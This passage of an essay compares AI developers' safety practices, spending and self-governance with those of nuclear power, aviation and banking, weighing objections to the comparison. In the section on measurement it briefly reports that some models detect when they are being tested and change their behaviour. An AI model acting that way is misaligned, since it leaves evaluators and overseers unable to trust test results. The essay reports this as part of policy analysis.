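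Even a company with a detailed policy may not know whether its safeguards work. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD study of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. Nuclear plants can count emergency shutdowns and airlines can count accidents. AI developers have begun to disclose incidents, but the report found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting them to their safety documents.

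RAND compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and warned that excessive requirements for AI could limit innovation and keep out small companies. This is a good argument against copying nuclear regulation in full, but a weaker one against inspecting the few companies that say their products might cause human extinction.

### Spending on safety

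Money would be a useful measure of seriousness, but nobody seems to have published comparable figures for these industries. The available numbers measure different things:

| Spending | Amount | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| INPO and the NRC, 2010 | About 2.6% | Estimated sales of nuclear electricity |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Computing power it had secured by then, over four years |
| What its safety team reportedly received | 1–2% | Computing power |
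| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | About 20% extra | Computing power for the monitored work |
| Human customer checks by a DNA supplier | 7–20% | The price of a single gene order |

The nuclear figure is a rough estimate. INPO's budget was $99 million and the NRC's was about ten times as much, which together comes to roughly $10.5 million for each of the 104 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 91% of its maximum output would sell about $400 million of electricity a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. The estimate leaves out what utilities spent on their own safety staff and equipment, which was probably far more.

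The table therefore cannot show that AI developers spend less on safety than reactor operators. Even with full accounts, the comparison would be difficult because much AI safety work, such as getting a model to follow instructions reliably, also makes the product better and easier to sell.

### The case against the claim

Measuring the gap between a developer's stated concern and its actions penalises honesty. Two developers could have identical models and safeguards, but one says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other says there is none. By this measure, the honest developer has a large gap and the other has none, although the public faces the same danger from both.

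AI developers and their staff have been unusually open. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By contrast, the public learned of Boeing employees' worries about the 737 MAX mainly from investigators, after two crashes.

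A fairer comparison would apply the same outside estimate of the danger to every developer, whatever its leaders say. Anthropic would then look better than Mistral or xAI, as it does in the AI Safety Index. This would change the ranking of AI companies, but it would not close the gap between AI and nuclear power unless the outside estimate were extremely low. A company that acknowledges a grave risk and takes it anyway also has less of an excuse than one that failed to notice it.

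The scores are also a poor basis for comparing industries. Researchers scored AI companies on the White House commitments by looking for public documents, whereas INPO sends inspectors into nuclear plants. Nobody has applied either method to both industries, so nobody knows what a typical reactor operator would have scored on public documents alone. That score might have been quite low, because INPO's reports are so secret.

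AI risks are harder to measure than those of a reactor or an aircraft. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives two reasons: capabilities change so quickly that a test before release is soon out of date, and experts disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*), which a mechanical part such as a valve cannot do.

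Rost compared six ways of governing AI. The US Food and Drug Administration did well on accountability because it can order recalls and withdraw medical devices from sale. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest design. But they covered the most capable systems, so Rost could not tell whether oversight was weak because the institutions were immature or because the technology was harder to oversee. The same uncertainty applies to the nine cases. Still, difficulty of measurement does not explain why companies lack things that are easy to set up, such as an internal audit.

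Finally, the older industries are not a random sample. People study nuclear power because it is, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". Other choices, such as banking, would make AI look less exceptional. Behrens and Özcan recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators trusted banks to assess and manage their own risks. The banks took on more and more risk, and Congress imposed stricter rules only in 2010.

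These objections rule out a precise ranking of industries, but they do less to explain why companies that warn of extinction still set their own risk limits.

### When voluntary schemes work

Comparing industries can be useful even when they differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has many more uses, is easier to hide and is developing in less predictable ways. Hatz replies that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

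Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both, because companies have expertise and resources that regulators need. They address five of their seven recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the other two to national regulators. This division of labour fits the history of INPO and the airlines' data sharing.

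AI developers have one of the conditions that helped INPO. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that they share a reputation, so a disaster at one company could hurt them all. But they lack two other conditions that helped INPO: no insurer effectively requires them to join a safety body, and they compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear utilities served separate regions.

Loke asked a different question, which was what makes self-governance likely to begin at all. Loke listed about 20 possible cases, studied six and found five factors that seemed to help:

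| Factor | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The danger is prominent | Yes, especially since the summer's security incidents |
| The government may step in | Yes in Europe and some American states, less clearly in Washington |
| The field is small | Yes at the frontier, where six companies signed the White House accord |
| Gatekeepers demand restraint | Only partly, since possible gatekeepers such as Microsoft and Amazon also develop models |
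| Respected scientists support it | Yes, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |

Loke spent only an hour or two on each case at the first stage, calls the ratings subjective and doubts how far the findings apply elsewhere. The findings do fit the recent burst of promises from AI developers. But the factors concern whether companies and scientists start to govern themselves, not whether they continue once doing so becomes expensive.

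One of Loke's most successful cases began in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop colleagues from publishing research that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold an important result, and journals later helped withhold sensitive papers. The physicists feared a wartime enemy, and after the war the American government turned their voluntary secrecy into law.
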